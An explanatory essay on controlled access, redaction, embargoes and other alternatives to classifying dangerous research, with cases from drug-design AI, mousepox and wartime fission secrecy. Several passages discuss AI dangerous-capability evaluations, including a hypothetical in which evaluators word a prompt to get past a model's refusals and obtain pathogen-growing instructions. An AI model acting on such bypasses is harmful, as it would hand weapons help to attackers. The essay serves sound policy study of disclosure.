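# Controlled Access and Partial Disclosure as Alternatives to Classifying Research

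## What lies between publishing a finding and classifying it?

Controlled access and partial disclosure let some people check research without making it available to everyone. They are needed when research is dangerous (a method that makes a virus spread more easily, a working attack on hospital software) or private (tax records, genomes). Publishing such work openly gives it to criminals and hostile armies as well as colleagues, while classifying it keeps it from most criminals but also from most colleagues, including some who would have found its errors. Statisticians, geneticists, journal editors, software engineers and cryptographers have each developed methods between these extremes, mostly for problems in their own fields. People who test AI systems for dangerous abilities now face much the same problem.

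### Classification and clearances

A government classifies information by legally restricting it to people who hold a security clearance and need it for their work. In the United States, Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information* (White House, 2009), sets the main rules. It defines three levels by the harm an official expects from a leak: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Only the President, the Vice President, agency heads and officials with a written delegation may make the initial decision to classify something, and they must be able to identify or describe the damage. The subjects they may classify include science that relates to national security, weaknesses in infrastructure, and anything about weapons of mass destruction. Information normally stays classified for ten years,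 though the official can set a period of up to 25.

A person may read classified material only if an agency has judged them eligible (what people usually mean by a clearance), they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they have a need to know that particular information. The last condition probably restricts access the most. A physicist with a Top Secret clearance who is merely curious about a colleague's secret result is not entitled to see it.

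The need-to-know condition is awkward for science because readers the author did not choose often find the errors, such as a rival, a statistician from another field, or a student who tries and fails to repeat the experiment. These people are not assigned to the project, so they have no need to know. Agencies can waive the condition for historians and former senior officials, but the order has no matching waiver for a scientist who wants to check a result.

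The classification system has safeguards against abuse. Officials may not classify information to hide administrative error or spare an agency embarrassment, and they may not classify basic research that has no clear relation to national security. Only people already authorized to see the material can challenge a classification they think improper and appeal to an interagency panel. An outsider can request a declassification review, but must do so without knowing what the document contains, and the agency may refuse even to confirm that the document exists if its existence is itself secret. These procedures review only the decision to keep something secret, so checking the science is left to the few people permitted to read it.

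### The two-way choice in US policy

In the early 1980s, American officials worried that the Soviet Union was acquiring US scientific knowledge. Admiral Bobby Inman, then deputy director of the Central Intelligence Agency, told a meeting of scientists in January 1982 that their wish to publish freely was bound to conflict with the government's need to protect some information. The physicist Dale Corson quoted him at the start of *What price security?* (Corson, 1983). By then Corson had chaired the National Academy of Sciences panel that had to weigh these two interests. Its 1982 study, *Scientific Communication and National Security*, is generally known as the Corson report.

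The panel found that a good deal of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little to the flow. It therefore argued for "security by accomplishment" instead of the "security through secrecy" that others were urging. The Federation of American Scientists (2012) reprinted the passage when Corson died. The panel reasoned that a country's long-term safety depends on its scientific and economic vitality, and that openness supports both. This argument is about how fast a nation's science advances, and finding errors is at most one part of it.

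President Reagan set federal policy on the question three years later with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). The directive covers federally funded "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, as distinct from proprietary work and industrial development. The products of fundamental research are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security requires control, the government is to use classification. An agency must decide whether to classify research before it awards a grant, and must review its grants periodically afterward. It may not otherwise restrict how the research is conducted or reported, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

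Under the policy, an agency can either classify a finding or let it be published. One advantage is that a program officer who dislikes a paragraph in a professor's paper can't quietly pressure the professor to drop it. The paragraph stays unless someone with the authority to classify takes formal responsibility for making it secret. The White House (1985) presented the policy as an answer to the fear that efforts to stop technology leaking abroad would stifle the free exchange of fundamental science.

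*Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article of the period, held that the directive and its cover memorandum left a loophole through which the administration was reasserting control. Harold Relyea, whose book *Silencing Science* the Federation of American Scientists cited, likewise judged that the directive reflected the Corson report only imperfectly. The directive's wording on statutes leaves one clear opening, since Congress can restrict by law what the directive leaves free.

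NSDD-189 still appears to stand. The Pentagon reaffirmed it in guidance cleared for release in August 2025, according to COGR, an association that tracks federal rules for research universities. Under the guidance, officials should avoid publication reviews and export-control conditions on fundamental research unless a statute or regulation requires them. The law firm Mayer Brown still described the directive as current in March 2026, in *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026). That description predates the White House science strategy of August 2026, which calls for new ways to safeguard American research, according to *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (Graham, 2026).

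Since then, new restrictions have mainly concerned who may take part in open research. Congress has barred the Pentagon from funding universities to do fundamental research in collaboration with foreign institutions on an official list, which now has 130 entries, most of them Chinese. In August 2026 the department went further and gave a group of universities two weeks to audit their foreign partnerships, as Mondaq's *The Pentagon Gives 30 Universities Two Weeks To Audit And Report* (2026) describes. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* makes clear that such rules apply to unclassified work, which can still be published openly. COGR also expects trouble from new rules on "controlled unclassified information", a government label for material that is sensitive but not classified, because they could blur the line that the directive drew.

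US export law also gives careful scientists some reason to avoid the middle ground between publishing and classifying. Mayer Brown explains that research is exempt from controls on technology with both civil and military uses if the researchers intend to publish it and have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. A laboratory that agreed to hold back a dangerous method might therefore lose the exemption and then need a license before showing the method to a foreign doctoral student.

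Much research also falls outside the choice between publishing and classifying. NSDD-189 applies to federally funded work. The 2009 order permits classification only of information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. Neither ordinarily covers a company that studies its own product with its own money, so the company decides what to publish.

### The arrangements in between

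Most of the intermediate arrangements depend on *vetted outsiders*, reviewers approved to see restricted material who neither work for its holder nor hold a clearance. These arrangements also need a *gatekeeper* that controls access to the material and can limit what reviewers say about it. The gatekeeper is often the organization that produced the material, but sometimes it is a *custodian*, a third party that holds the material and decides on requests.

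An *enclave* is a controlled place or computer system where approved people analyze restricted material without removing it. Staff check each table or result before the researcher may take it away, a step called *output review*. The standard example is a research data center, where outsiders work on confidential government records. If a government statistical agency runs the enclave, a researcher who leaks a record can be prosecuted under statute. Operators of other enclaves rely on contracts to enforce their rules.

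Under *controlled access*, an applicant describes a project, signs a use agreement and often receives a copy of the material to keep on their own machines, as happens with many collections of human genomes. The usual penalty for breaking the agreement is the loss of future access. After sending a copy, the holder mostly has to trust the recipient to follow the agreement.

*Redacted publication* releases a finding to everyone with the dangerous or confidential parts removed. For example, authors may announce what they did and what it showed but withhold the method. Journal policy and the authors' own restraint keep the missing parts out of print, but neither can stop a capable reader from working them out. Similarly, under the 2009 White House order, classifiers must move secret material into a classified addendum whenever practicable if it makes up a small part of a document.

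Under an *embargo*, the parties agree to keep a finding secret until a set date or event. For example, someone who discovers a software flaw tells the maker privately, then publishes once the maker has fixed it or the agreed time has run out. The practice relies largely on professional custom, sometimes backed by a contract. A finder who publishes early loses the trust of others in the field but may face no other penalty.

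The last arrangement is *proof without disclosure*. Cryptographers have devised procedures, most famously the zero-knowledge proof, that let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Mathematics protects the secret, so its safety doesn't depend on anyone's promise. The method works only for statements that a computer could check, and "this file has not changed since March" is far easier to put in that form than "this experiment was well designed".

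### See, probe, reproduce, report

The natural way to compare such different arrangements is by whether they let a reviewer do what is needed to catch a mistake and make it known. First, the reviewer has to *see* the evidence itself, since a summary by the people who produced it may leave out the flaw. Seeing is rarely enough, so the reviewer also has to *probe* the evidence by running a different analysis, changing an assumption, or asking a question the authors did not ask. The reviewer also has to be able to *reproduce* the result independently, which can expose errors that reading alone would miss. Finally, the reviewer has to be free to *report* the outcome, even if the gatekeeper dislikes it.

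Each arrangement grants some of these and denies others. The table gives the typical case.

| Arrangement | See | Probe | Reproduce | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open publication | Everyone | Everyone, as far as data and materials are public | Anyone with the skill and equipment | Freely |
| Enclave | Approved people, on site or by remote login | Yes, with the tools available inside | Other approved people, inside | Only what passes output review |
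| Controlled access | Approved applicants | Yes, often on their own machines | Other approved applicants | Within the use agreement |
| Redacted publication | Everyone, but only in part | Only the visible part | Seldom, if the method is missing | Freely, on the visible part |
| Embargo | A few people at first, everyone later | The same few, then everyone | The same few, then everyone | Only after the date or event |
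| Proof without disclosure | Nobody | Only the claim that the prover chose | Anyone can recheck the proof, not the research | Freely |
| Classification | Cleared people with a need to know | The same people | The same people | Only to one another |

The fourth column is easy to overlook. Suppose a reviewer with full access finds a serious error but has agreed not to disclose it. The public then knows only that an independent expert reviewed the work, and will probably trust the result more than before. By this measure, such a review may be worse than having no review.

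### What hazardous evidence about AI looks like

Three AI terms recur below. A model's *weights* are the numbers that make it up, which it learned in training. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model and alter it, for instance by training it not to refuse requests. A *prompt* is the text or other input a user gives the model. A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model can help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

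Suppose evaluators test whether a model would help an untrained person grow a dangerous pathogen. The developer has trained the model to refuse such requests, but the evaluators find a wording that gets around the refusal. The model replies with correct laboratory instructions, including a step that textbooks leave out. The evaluators announce that the model gives real help to would-be attackers.

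A skeptic could fairly ask whether the model's instructions are correct, whether a search engine would have found them anyway, and whether the prompt already contained half the answer. Nobody can answer these questions without seeing the prompt and the reply. But publishing the prompt lets every user of the model get the same instructions, and publishing the reply gives them to people who have never used the model. If the evaluators withhold both, everyone else has to trust their account.

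The developer usually controls access to evidence like this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products. When a developer grants deeper access, it does so under a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and it can substantially influence the assessment's scope, its timing and what is published. Several of the paper's authors work for organizations that carry out such assessments, so they know these contracts firsthand and have a stake in better ones. The paper recommends giving auditors deep access under tight security, with full reports going to company boards and sometimes to regulators, and summarized or redacted versions to everyone else. In the terms used here, that is roughly an enclave combined with a redacted publication.

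Meanwhile, a June 2026 US executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyberattack abilities of AI models, and to share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order creates no power to license models or block their release, so developers can still publish their own tests. But an outside scientist who suspects that the government's test measures the wrong thing will need either a clearance or an agency willing to share the test in order to check.

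## Which part of a finding should be withheld?

Usually only some parts of a dangerous finding are dangerous. Researchers can publish or withhold four parts separately: the finding's *existence* (the fact that somebody made it), the *method* (how they did the work), the *result* (what the work showed) and the *artifact* (what the work produced or used, such as a virus, a list of molecules or a set of test questions). People who want to misuse a finding may need different parts from people who want to check it. Withholding works best for a part that is badly needed for misuse but mostly unnecessary for checking.

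| Part | What a misuser gains from it | What a checker loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | A reason to look, and sometimes proof that the thing is possible | Any chance to ask questions, or to notice that unwelcome findings go unpublished |
| Method | Instructions, or an outline that a skilled person can fill in | The means to repeat the work or spot a bad design |
| Result | Knowledge of what works, which saves failed attempts | The claim itself |
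| Artifact | The dangerous thing, ready to use | The direct evidence, where mistakes in the raw material would show |

The artifact causes the most trouble, because what an attacker most wants is often also the best evidence that the claim is true.

### How each part can do harm

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He sorted these hazards partly by the form the information takes. A *data hazard* comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon, or a detailed laboratory protocol. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without a detailed specification. Bostrom's example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all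 the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Deleting the quantities and temperatures from a methods section therefore addresses the data hazard but may leave the idea hazard in place.

An *attention hazard* arises when someone draws attention to a potent idea or piece of data, even one that is already known. Attackers can choose from many ways of doing harm, so learning which ones worry experts helps them. This is the main danger in revealing that a finding exists, and often in revealing its result. It also weakens authors' common defense that everything in their paper was already public.

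Bostrom's *template hazard* covers things people learn by imitation, such as a firm's way of organizing its work or the behavior of a bad role model. A full record of an expert solving a problem could plausibly pose the same hazard, because a reader would learn what to try after a failure, which methods sections rarely mention.

A *signaling hazard* arises when an action indirectly reveals some hidden quality of the person who takes it. Bostrom's example is an able researcher who avoids an important topic because it also attracts cranks. People will also draw conclusions from what is withheld. If a company publishes test scores for four models but not for a fifth, most readers will guess why. Bostrom adds that concealment can attract attention, since an adversary who discovers an attempt to hide an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. Peter Wright's memoir *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom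 calls rather dull, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

Bostrom catalogued these harms but deliberately did not weigh them against the benefits of publishing. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) took up that question for biology in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*. They reject a single scale from openness to secrecy, because the right amount of disclosure depends on who might use the information. Scientists can share an easily discovered hazard widely if the likely attackers are few and highly skilled, since those attackers probably know it already. Publicizing such a hazard can be risky if the likely attackers are many and unskilled, because many of them would never have discovered it on their own.

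They also compare a dangerous project to a puzzle. Publishing one piece does less harm when many others are still missing, and the piece that is hardest to discover is the most hazardous to give away. That piece may be the hands-on skill needed to make a technique work, which scientists seldom write down, rather than a result. The aim is to disclose in whatever way gives well-meaning people the greatest advantage over attackers. This is good advice, but it rests on three case histories and the writers' judgment of them, and nobody can measure how much of the puzzle a given paragraph would fill in.

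Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) at RAND, a policy research organization, have tried to turn such judgments into a procedure. Under their *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, research teams assess hazards before, during and after a project. The teams score probability and impact on a five-point scale, and a matrix converts the two scores into one of four classes: no risk, some risk, major risk or critical risk. Low-risk work goes ahead without restriction. High-risk work may continue with limits on publishing details such as methods or data, and in rare cases the institution may stop the project. An independent body oversees the judgments of the lead scientist and management.

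The procedure has not been peer reviewed, and its writers acknowledge that it relies heavily on institutions regulating themselves. A more basic limitation is that a single grade can't show which part of a project is dangerous. Two projects could both be graded "major risk", one because of its protocol and the other because of a DNA sequence, and different information would need to be removed from each. The four-part division is most useful here, after deciding that something is risky and before deciding what to remove.

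### The case of the 40,000 molecules

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug-discovery company, had to decide in practice which parts of a finding to withhold. It was invited to speak at a 2021 conference on how new science affects the treaties against chemical and biological weapons. Its talk was to cover how AI for drug discovery could be misused. One of the organizers was Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss federal institute for protection against such weapons.

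The company's program, MegaSyn, proposes new molecules and scores them using predictive models. The scoring normally rewards a predicted effect on a disease and penalizes predicted toxicity. The team changed it to reward both, and steered the search toward compounds like the nerve agent VX. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the job took a little programming, open-source data, a 2015 Mac and less than six hours of machine time.

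The run produced 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* reports that they included VX and other known chemical weapons, although the training data contained none of these agents. Many of the other molecules were new, and the model predicted they would be more toxic than the known weapons.

Fabio Urbina, Ekins and two specialists in arms control described the experiment in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022. They disclosed that it had taken place, outlined the method and summarized the result. They withheld the molecules and showed some details of the method only to the journal's reviewers. They had censored the text before submitting it, and Spiez Laboratory had approved it, but the editor and reviewers cut more. The company's account, *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*, describes how hard it was to give enough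 information not to be "super vague". It also says the company would never share the molecules, though people have emailed to ask for them.

Specialists could check the central claim, that turning a drug-design model toward toxicity takes little effort, fairly well from the outline. One critic, von Csefalvay (2022), accepted it in *A different shade of grey* without seeing any of the molecules, because anyone in the field knows that an algorithm built to reduce toxicity can also increase it. He estimated that the work would take a few hours and about $100 of rented computing. A skeptic could also repeat the experiment with similar open-source tools, but this would produce a second list of candidate poisons.

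Without the list, readers could not tell how many of the 40,000 structures were chemically sensible, or how accurate the toxicity predictions were for molecules unlike those in the training data. They also could not tell how strongly the team had steered the search, which matters because the company treated the rediscovery of VX as validation. A program can find VX more easily if its users point it at VX-like compounds, and the published outline doesn't show how much easier that would make the test.

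The authors did not make or test any of the new molecules, or examine whether a chemist could produce them. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review of computational drug design, therefore interprets the experiment as showing how easily someone can redirect such a model, but not as showing that any particular new structure is toxic.

Von Csefalvay doubts that the molecules matter much, because current models can't reliably judge whether a compound is practical to manufacture, a weapon needs other properties besides toxicity (it must survive sunlight, for example), and attackers already have agents that are lethal enough. In *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022) agree that the older agents would be easier to use, because ways of making them are known and partly published. Their view carries some weight, since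 one of them also co-wrote the MegaSyn paper.

If they are right, withholding the list gave the public little protection, but that does not mean the authors should have published it.

The paper's main claim did not depend on the list of molecules, so withholding the list did little to hinder people checking that claim. There was also a safety reason to withhold it, since nobody could rule out that a few of the structures were more dangerous than they looked. But without the list, the hardest claim for readers to check was the secondary one, that the model had found new molecules deadlier than VX, which was the kind of claim that made headlines.

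### Dividing an AI evaluation

A dangerous-capability evaluation has the same four parts. In an invented example, a developer hires virologists to write 150 questions about rescuing failed experiments with dangerous viruses. Testers put each question to the model ten times, the virologists mark the answers, and the model scores 72%. The finding's existence is the fact that the developer ran the test. The method includes the number of attempts, the marking rules and whether the model's safeguards were on. The result is the 72%. The artifact is the set of questions, the marking guide and the transcripts of the model's answers.

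If the developer hides the existence of the test, outsiders learn nothing from it and have less reason to trust the tests they do hear about. Suppose a model is dangerous and the developer runs five independent evaluations, each with a one-in-five chance of missing the danger. The chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The developer could then publish only that evaluation. The report would be accurate, but an outsider who didn't know about the other four would wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

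If the developer publishes the score without the method, the number is close to meaningless. Suppose the testers count a question as correct when any of the ten attempts succeeds. A model that gives the right answer only 12% of the time would then score about 72% (1 − 0.88¹⁰, if the attempts are independent and the questions equally hard). If the testers average over all the attempts instead, a model that scores 72% is right 72% of the time, which makes it far more reliable for an attacker. A low score can also mislead, because the testers may not have tried very hard, or may have left on safeguards that an attacker would know how to remove.

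Publishing the method but withholding the score lets outsiders criticize the design of the test, but they can't tell whether the model is dangerous. The security benefit is probably small, because a misuser who learns the score finds out which model to try, which is an attention hazard, but learns nothing about viruses. Withholding the score will also make people suspect that it is high, whether or not they are right.

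The developer's case for withholding is strongest for the questions and transcripts, because they may contain correct advice on growing dangerous viruses. Outsiders would still have a clear claim and a design they could criticize, but they couldn't see whether the marking guide was wrong or whether the markers gave credit for fluent but wrong answers. These mistakes can push the score up or down.

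A checker can find such faults without seeing the whole artifact. Suppose 15 of the 150 questions have a wrong answer in the marking guide. A vetted outsider who reads 30 questions chosen at random has about a 97% chance of seeing at least one of the faulty ones. The outsider still needs the expertise to recognize the fault, and the developer can't pick the sample because it has to be random.

### When "withhold the artifact" fails

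A common rule is to withhold the artifact and publish the rest. This works only if the artifact is hard to rebuild from what is published. The rule suits the hypothetical virology test, because knowing that testers asked 150 questions about failed experiments doesn't give anyone the answers.

Restricting access to a dangerous material does little good when the method for making it can be described briefly. In 2001, as Lewis and colleagues recount, Australian researchers who wanted to control mouse populations added a single immune-system gene to the mousepox virus. The altered virus killed mice that had been vaccinated against the ordinary one. Mousepox is related to smallpox, which raised the fear that someone could alter smallpox in the same way. Locking up the mouse virus would have done almost nothing to address this fear, because the danger lay in the method and the news that it had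 worked, which could both be conveyed in a sentence.

Removing the method would also have had drawbacks. The Australian government favored publication largely because another group might make the same change to a contagious virus without realizing what it could create. Some experts also credited the paper with prompting work on smallpox drugs, since it showed that a vaccine alone might not be enough. A warning to "be careful with pox viruses" would have achieved much less. Lewis and colleagues conclude only that the case for disclosure must be stronger when the worst outcome is a catastrophe for civilization. That seems right, but it doesn't settle whether the case for publishing this paper was strong enough.

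The MegaSyn case partly shares this problem. The researchers withheld the list, but a computational chemist who read the outline could make a similar one. Withholding it mainly stopped people without that skill, which still has some value if unskilled attackers outnumber skilled ones, as Lewis and colleagues suggest.

With AI models, the method and the artifact can be the same few lines of text, such as a prompt that gets around a model's refusals. Describing how testers did it reveals the prompt or something close to it. In such cases it is probably better to withhold the method as well and publish the result, for instance that two testers got past the refusals within an afternoon. Outsiders would have to take the result on trust until someone they trusted had tried the prompt.

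The rule also fails when the artifact is the only real evidence. For example, evaluators might say that a model supplied a laboratory step missing from textbooks. A careful account of their method makes the claim more believable, but outsiders can't check it without seeing the model's answer.

A decision about what to withhold may be sound when it is made but not later. Lewis and colleagues advise authors to consider how hazardous information will become as techniques get cheaper. A published virus sequence becomes more dangerous once laboratories can build the virus from it, and by then the authors can't take it back.

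A better rule is to withhold the part that a likely misuser needs and would find hardest to rebuild from what is published. Often this will be the artifact. In the mousepox study it was the method, but another Australian group argued that the method was already obvious to specialists. If so, there may have been little left to withhold.

Researchers can also avoid making the artifact. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* recommends that anyone who finds a flaw in the software that screens synthetic DNA orders should take as few steps as possible toward an actual biological hazard. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals did something like this when it stopped at predictions and made no chemicals. Ekins has since asked whether the company should have done even the computer run, and recommends weighing the benefits and risks before starting.

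Lewis and colleagues give a practical reason to decide early what to withhold. They warn that a late attempt at secrecy can backfire, because a public argument over whether to suppress a finding also publicizes it and shows attackers which approaches the experts fear. The MegaSyn team presented its experiment at the conference before the journal's editor cut anything.

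## Does announcing a dangerous result give most of it away?

Researchers who withhold a method or an artifact usually still announce that the work succeeded. The announcement may be the most useful part for some rivals, because they no longer risk pursuing something impossible. This can be true even if the announcement has none of the suggestive details of what Bostrom calls an idea hazard.

Suppose a rival values success at 100, an attempt costs 20, and the rival thinks there is a 10% chance that success is possible. The expected gain is 0.10 × 100 − 20 = −10, so the rival stays out. Then somebody announces success. The rival's estimate rises to 100%, the expected gain becomes 100 − 20 = 80, and the rival starts work without having learned any technical details.

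The example depends on how much the rival doubted feasibility beforehand. A rival who already put feasibility at 60% would have expected a gain of 40 and tried anyway. The example also assumes that any rival can complete a feasible project. If this rival had only a 15% chance of succeeding, its expected gain after the announcement would be 0.15 × 100 − 20 = −5, and it would still stay out. The rival also has to believe the announcement. Hiroshima left little doubt, but a press release might raise the rival's estimate only to 50%, which would be enough here because the expected gain would be 30.

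### Fission and the attempt to hide it

German chemists discovered in December 1938 that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, a process called fission. Within weeks of hearing the news in January 1939, physicists at several American laboratories had repeated the experiment. This fits the argument that announcing a result gives most of it away, but the experiment was unusually easy to repeat because the laboratories already had the equipment and the news included the method, which was to aim neutrons at uranium. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash et al., 1986) describes the possibility of a bomb as common knowledge at the time.

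It was harder to find out whether fission releases further neutrons, which could split more nuclei and start a chain reaction. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, found that the physicists working on this in Paris believed laboratories everywhere were racing them to the answer, but only one other group, at Columbia University in New York, was running a similar experiment.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee working with the Columbia physicists, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. When he told Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist there, that fission work should stay secret, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris on February 2, warning of bombs and promising to cable if the Americans agreed to hold anything back. No cable came, and in March the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

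The Columbia physicists had found the same thing, and they sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on March 16, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then argued for secrecy. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he gave way to the majority and asked the journal to delay publication.

Szilard's group proposed that authors send papers to journals as usual, to establish who was first, but that the journals delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two leading British physicists promised support. Niels Bohr agreed to go along, though he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

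The French refused. They thought a bomb was many years away, expected others to publish first, and needed discoveries to raise money for nuclear power. The proposal had also reached them from two refugees, and they might have taken it more seriously from Fermi or Bohr. A news agency's mistake made matters worse. It had reported that a Washington group saw the crucial neutrons in February, when the group had seen only a harmless by-product, and the French concluded that the secret was already out. On April 7 they sent *Nature* an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. (The true figure is about 2.5.)

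The estimate appeared on April 22 and convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. George Thomson warned the British government, and German physicists wrote to the education ministry and the War Office. Weart credits the publication with starting official research programs in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. The French had raised other people's estimates of feasibility without publishing a design for a reactor or a bomb. This resembles the worked example, although the French had also supplied a measurement that others could use.

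After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but American journals continued to print papers on it. Szilard held back his calculations on reactors. He also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element suitable for fission, later named plutonium. In June 1940, two Berkeley physicists published the first step of that process without noticing its connection to fission.

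Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had just begun asking journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of physicists before printing them. Within a few weeks the committee was deciding, without government participation, what American journals could print on fission.

The silence itself alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov. *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs* (Pais, 1990) recounts how he noticed that American, British and German journals had stopped mentioning fission, correctly inferred that scientists there were working on something secret, and wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to urge a Soviet effort. Igor Golovin, who worked on the Soviet bomb, believed the letter may have played some role, but a reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought it unclear whether the letter made a difference by itself. Flerov had in any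 case learned less than an announcement would have told him. He could tell that other countries thought a bomb worth attempting, but not that one would work, which nobody had yet shown.

### The graphite measurement

A reactor fueled with natural uranium needs a *moderator*, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was very scarce. In spring 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons and got a very low figure. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish it, and Fermi lost his temper. But George Pegram, the senior physicist who had earlier judged secrecy hopeless, also asked him to keep the figure secret, and Fermi did.

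In January 1941 Walther Bothe made a similar measurement in Heidelberg and concluded that graphite would not work as a moderator. According to the conventional account in *Piles of piles* (2020), Bothe found that neutrons diffused about 35 centimeters through his graphite, when the correct value was about 50, and Germany dropped graphite. German physicists turned to heavy water and never obtained enough. Weart thought that publishing the American figure "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war. If so, simply announcing that graphite would work would have given away the valuable secret.

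Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) dispute this in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. Physicists express absorption in millibarns, and a lower number is better for a moderator. Fermi's figure for carbon was 3.0 and Bothe's was 7.5. By a German calculation, no reactor could work above 7.8. Fermi's figure was close to the modern value of about 3.2, but Park and colleagues think he got it by mistake, because his commercial graphite was too impure to give such a low reading. The Americans repeated the measurement in 1942 and got 4.9.

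Bothe's graphite contained about seven parts per million of boron, which strongly absorbs neutrons. Even after correcting his figures, Park and colleagues conclude that his graphite was impractical as a moderator. The Americans succeeded with graphite after finding an exceptionally pure petroleum coke (the raw material for graphite) in Pennsylvania and heating it in hotter furnaces. Germany's imports of American petroleum coke had stopped in January 1940. By February 1942, the German army knew that boron had contaminated Bothe's sample, but it judged purer carbon practically impossible to make.

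On this account, publication would have given the Germans a number that Werner Heisenberg had already predicted, but not the coke needed to make purer graphite. It might still have given them a reason to look for purer graphite in 1940. A Siemens manager claimed after the war that his company could have supplied a small quantity that year, but the Americans wanted 250 tons for their large-scale experiment. The secret probably mattered less than Weart supposed, but nobody can show that it didn't matter at all.

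German secrecy also kept a correction from Bothe, who needed it. Wilhelm Hanle, at Göttingen, found the boron within months of Bothe's experiment. The army distributed reports only to people it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never learned of Hanle's result directly. Park and colleagues calculate that with this result and a better value for how carbon scatters neutrons, Bothe could have arrived at 5.0, almost the same as the American figure of 1942.

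### Skills that an announcement does not transfer

The main counterargument concerns *tacit knowledge*, the skill people acquire through practice and can't fully write down. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that bomb design depends heavily on it. They suggest that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, a later generation would partly have to reinvent the bomb, even with the old documents.

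They point out that the first bomb designers badly misjudged how hard the job would be. They recounted in The Independent that a future Nobel laureate advised Teller not to join Los Alamos, the wartime bomb laboratory, because designing the weapon would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them to work on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

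Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes a similar case about biological weapons in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She argues that programs with money and access to the scientific literature still struggled when they lacked experienced people, or when secrecy and poor management kept the experienced people they had from working together.

In the worked example, tacit knowledge affects the chance that a rival can complete a feasible project, and an announcement leaves that chance roughly unchanged. This is a good reason to expect delay, especially for weapons that someone has to manufacture, but a weaker one for dangerous text or software, which a rival can use without the skill to write it.

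### The Nth Country Experiment

In May 1964 the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design an atomic bomb using only public information. Both had recently finished doctorates on unrelated subjects. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment, after the worry that some unknown "Nth country" would be next to get the bomb. A third physicist, Robert Selden, joined in 1965.

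The rules in *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) required the designers to avoid classified information and aim for a yield large enough to matter militarily. When they needed a calculation or an experiment, they described it in writing, and a committee of laboratory staff supplied the result. They could assume that any material could be made into any shape, so they did not have to solve manufacturing problems. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) explains that the committee insisted on written exchanges so that nobody could give a hint by looking surprised.

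Some hints leaked anyway. A department secretary once rushed to collect notices for a seminar on americium-242 because someone had distributed them before they were declassified. The designers, who were already considering which isotopes might be useful, concluded that this one was important to the laboratory.

They spent three person-years over two and a half years and submitted a design for a plutonium implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze the plutonium from all sides. They believed they could have finished a simpler uranium design much sooner, but they chose implosion because it was a more appealing problem. Two Livermore physicists who reviewed the plan criticized this preference because a real government might care more about quick results.

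Whether the bomb would have worked is still partly secret. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining The Nth Country Experiment*, noted that censors had removed the key passages from the report. In the remaining text, the two reviewers wrote that Livermore's calculations disagreed with the designers' numbers and that confidence in the expected yield seemed unwarranted. Wellerstein suspected a yield of a few kilotons at most.

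The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that obtains and publishes government records, has since released papers in which officials call the experiment a success and the design workable. Dobson also remembered a senior colleague saying the explosion would have been of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb's. The papers make it more likely that the experiment succeeded, though they mostly contain the laboratory's verdict without the calculations behind it.

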